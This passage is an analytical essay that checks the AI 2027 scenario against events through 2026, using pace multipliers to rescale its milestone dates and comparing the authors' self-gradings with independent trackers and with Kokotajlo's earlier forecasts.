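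Lifland agrees that the title was one reason people focused on the date more than the group had expected. He still thinks the scenario did good overall. It got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases, and he thinks many readers rightly came to believe that AGI could arrive soon. This defence is reasonable for readers who had never considered an early date, but it doesn't cover those who came away believing that AGI would arrive in 2027, since the authors thought it more likely to come later.

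The group wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single one would make it look too confident. But the endings split only in late 2027, when AI is already doing most of OpenBrain's research. They show that the group was unsure whether things would end well, but not that it was unsure how soon AI would reach that point. To show the uncertainty about timing, the group could have published a second version in which the same progress took until the 2030s.

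## What can be learned from a scenario as real events overtake it?

Anyone who writes a dated scenario can start checking it within months. Lifland and Kokotajlo do this for *AI 2027*, which describes a detailed path with dates. They check whether events are roughly following that path or a completely different one. If events are following it, they estimate how fast and move the remaining dates to match.

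They measure the speed with a *pace multiplier*, $p$, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a milestone comes $s$ months into the story, then

$$\text{new date} = \text{start date} + \frac{s}{p}$$

At a pace of 1 the dates stay the same, and at a pace of 0.5 every wait doubles.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading company about 21 months later, in January 2027, and reaches superintelligence after about 33 months, in January 2028. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was about 65 per cent as fast. At that rate, the milestones would come after about 32 and 51 months, in December 2027 and mid-2029, and the gap between them would grow from 12 months to about 18.

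Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even these dates were a little early, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When they used their formal model to account for this, the dates became mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A pace below 100 per cent doesn't show that the authors' forecasts were biased towards early dates, because they had set the story faster than their median forecasts. The story reaches superintelligence 33 months after publication. Someone whose median was the end of 2029, 57 months after publication, would have expected a pace of 33/57, or 58 per cent. At 65 per cent, events would be slightly ahead of her forecast.

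### What went into the 65 per cent

The February figure averages very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, scores in the scenario rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

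For coding time horizons, the relative pace of progress depends on which prediction is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the group had mistakenly drawn a different curve in its published graph, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. Applying these figures to the 21-month milestone gives dates of December 2026 and December 2027, respectively.

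The average also depends on the weights. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their 15 predictions into categories and got an average of 58 to 66 per cent. If they had counted each prediction equally, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. These figures are higher mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged 53 per cent.

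They preferred the categories because they are less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. That is a good reason, but the choice is still a judgement, and the dates are sensitive to it.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest February average by category | April 2028 | January 2030 |
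| 65% | February headline | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | February mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

All four rows use the same 15 results.

### Starting late and moving slowly

The lowest score in February was for uplift, here meaning how much AI speeds up AI software research. The group put its pace at 17 per cent. Taken literally, that pace would delay the 21-month milestone to 2035.

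The AI Futures Project thinks this grade is arguably too harsh. When the group published the scenario, METR had not yet released its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down, and the group's estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. By late 2025, it thought uplift had grown from a lower starting point to roughly the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

If uplift was about eight months behind and growing as fast as in the story, the milestone would also be about eight months late, arriving after 29 months, in September 2027. The formula gives a date eight years later because it treats a late start as slow progress. It takes two checks to distinguish them, because a fixed delay stays the same length while slow progress widens the gap each month.

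An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a milestone needs both better software and bigger data centres, and software is progressing at half the scenario's pace while data centres are progressing at one and a half times that pace. The average matches the scenario's pace, so the forecaster would leave the estimate at 21 months. But if the milestone has to wait for the software, it will take 42 months.

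### The gradings after February

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still assumed that progress was running at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would bring the Automated Coder in 2028. The group regraded the scenario in August and got 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It settled on about 75 per cent, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave this result only a little weight and moved his own forecast one month earlier.

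Some of the rise since February may come from changes to the list of predictions. The group dropped some older ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect isn't obvious.

The August review found that the scenario was clearly wrong about one development in China. In its chapter for mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. The group thought it would have heard if this had happened. The scenario was more accurate on some related details. It puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company's, and by one measure the real gap was about four months.

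The largest numerical error was about public attention. The scenario predicted that more people in a particular survey would name AI as an important issue, but the number didn't increase. The authors wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The authors accepted that outsiders should generally trust the survey more too. They also noted that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, and that leaving it out of the average would have given a faster pace and earlier dates.

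In November one measure moved ahead of the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also read the result as several months ahead of the scenario.

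Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Being five months ahead of the scenario after about 19 months means moving at 24/19, or about 1.3 times, its pace. In February the group had scored uplift, a closely related quantity, at 17 per cent. Neither figure can be used to rescale the whole scenario. At a pace of 1.3, AI would have taken over coding in August 2026, but that month all three of the group's forecasters still put their medians for the Automated Coder in late 2027 or later.

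The group now thinks that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance a little below 50 per cent. He thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, but worries that some are moving them too far too fast, and asks whether their forecasts should depend so much on the exact points on one graph.

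### Grading by other people

The authors chose the measures, estimated the values that nobody publishes and decided how to average them. They have graded themselves fairly strictly, as the uplift score shows, but other people's gradings are still a useful check.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025) found that the scenario's predictions for August were only about a month late. The scenario's predicted score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, was 65 per cent. An AI model scored 62 at the end of September, and a system built on another model scored 70 a few days later. On SWE-bench Verified, the post counted a score of 82 per cent against the predicted 85.

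Commenters drew gloomier conclusions from the same scores. One pointed out that August was only about four months after publication, so a delay of a month meant progress was 20 to 25 per cent slower than predicted. Another noted that the score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise 15 points in five months but rose 12 in six, a rate one third slower. This commenter also doubted that the 82 per cent score should count, since the model had made many attempts at each problem and submitted the best. Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 74.5 per cent came from an earlier model.

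The OSWorld result was also disputed, because the scenario referred to the original test and the new scores were on a corrected version. One model scored 28 per cent on the original and 36 on the corrected version, while another dropped from 38 to 31, so it was unclear whether the corrected version was easier. A forecaster can avoid some of these arguments by specifying the version of the test, the number of attempts allowed and the last day that counts.

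*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) covers much more of the scenario. Its author, who is independent of the AI Futures Project, tracked 53 predictions and sorted them into six groups by April 2026.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker lists 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 per cent, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 that are emerging or not yet testable, the share is 27 of 31, or 87 per cent. Neither figure measures pace, because a prediction that comes true a year early counts as a success even though its date was wrong by a year.

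The tracker is also not fully independent, since its author used the AI Futures Project's gradings as one of the reference points. But it shows that most predicted AI capabilities were behind the scenario's schedule, while several predicted developments in security and government were ahead of it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before an AI does something similar in the scenario. A single multiplier for the pace of progress would hide this difference between areas.

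The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed a more conservative forecast to the original AI 2027 project. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the company's reviewer found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events, but moved the company's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. The reviewer admits that it is hard to measure how many details of a story were right.

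Some parallels between the scenario and real events are loose. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs at a company that works closely with the government. In reality, the US defence secretary declared a whole company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both. But a reader who had used the scenario to predict Anthropic's relations with the government would have expected cooperation rather than a lawsuit.

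Vague predictions cause similar trouble in the authors' own review. They predicted that companies would update their models "frequently" and marked the prediction correct, but a reader who had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B-minus.

### What early success says about the later story

Rescaling assumes that the scenario is wrong only about speed, and by the same factor throughout. Suppose the scenario's 21 months before AI takes over coding consist of 12 months of ordinary progress and nine in which AI increasingly speeds up the research. If the first part takes 18.5 months instead of 12, a forecaster measures a pace of 65 per cent, but that is not direct evidence of how fast the second part will go.

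| Pace of the last nine months of the story | Total wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.5 months | Summer 2027 |
| 65% | 32 months | December 2027 |
| 30% | 48.5 months | April 2029 |

Tadepalli's objection to recent forecasts also applies to rescaling. People who expect AI to master other kinds of work slowly often say that companies will have trouble collecting the data, and fast progress in AI research is no reason to shorten the scenario's timeline for that work.

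Early predictions may also fail to distinguish the scenario from rival accounts. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* thought that even a hardcore sceptic would have been unlikely to expect the scenario's predictions for 2025 to be much further off than they were. Another sceptic agreed with nearly everything in the scenario until early 2027, when AI can keep improving itself with little human help. Suppose someone gives the scenario's general account a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the 2025 results had an 80 per cent chance of occurring under that account and a 60 per cent chance under the sceptical one, they should raise her estimate only to about 36 per cent.

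A slower scenario with its own predictions for the same tests would make this comparison easier, as a commenter on that post suggested. Without one, readers can tell how far reality is from *AI 2027*, but not whether another scenario would have come closer. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027.

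### A scenario that has run its course

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* can be checked over a longer period. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the essay's chapters for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 50 per cent and then 44 per cent. The grader thought this decline was natural for a story meant to get the general direction right, and judged the story's overall pace of progress accurate. The scores are subjective. The grader changed several after discussing them with Lifland, who had not reviewed them all carefully and does not endorse every one.

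Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, but most of his predictions about politics, international relations and culture did not. Besides written reasoning and $100 million training runs, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, agents that work in teams, the rough size of the largest training run in 2024, and enough revenue by 2023 to pay for runs that expensive.

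Nardo argues that forecasters like Kokotajlo earned their reputations when the future of AI depended mostly on technical progress, which they could predict by taking steady trends seriously. Politics has no comparable trends, and it increasingly determines what happens. This is a problem for the later chapters of *AI 2027*, which depend on a theft by China, a race between governments and a committee's vote. Kokotajlo's record from 2021 is a reason to trust his forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain date, but very little reason to trust those of how governments will respond.

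### Which errors matter

A wrong detail does little harm if a reader can replace it without changing what comes next. For example, if the public pays less attention to AI than in the scenario, companies can still automate their research on the same dates. A delay that affects every step equally also does little harm, since the multiplier corrects for it.

An error in a scenario is more serious when later events depend on it. In the story, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead was no more than two months. A shorter lead hardly changes when superhuman AI would arrive, but it changes what a slowdown would require. A company with a lead of several months can pause for a while on its own, whereas one that is a few weeks ahead needs its rivals to pause too.

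The scenario's error about China could matter in the same way. The committee in the story hesitates to slow down because a Chinese company is only two months behind. If China never concentrates its computing power and falls further behind, the committee would have more time, and the story's central choice, whether to slow down, would be easier. That choice would stay much the same if Chinese companies kept up without such a programme, and the scenario would then be wrong only about a detail.

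The scenario's dates depend most on the assumption that automated coding will speed up research. Suppose AI takes over coding on schedule, but research hardly speeds up because experiments still take as long to run. A grader who looked only at coding would report a pace of 100 per cent and leave superintelligence in January 2028, even though the scenario's reason for expecting it then no longer held.
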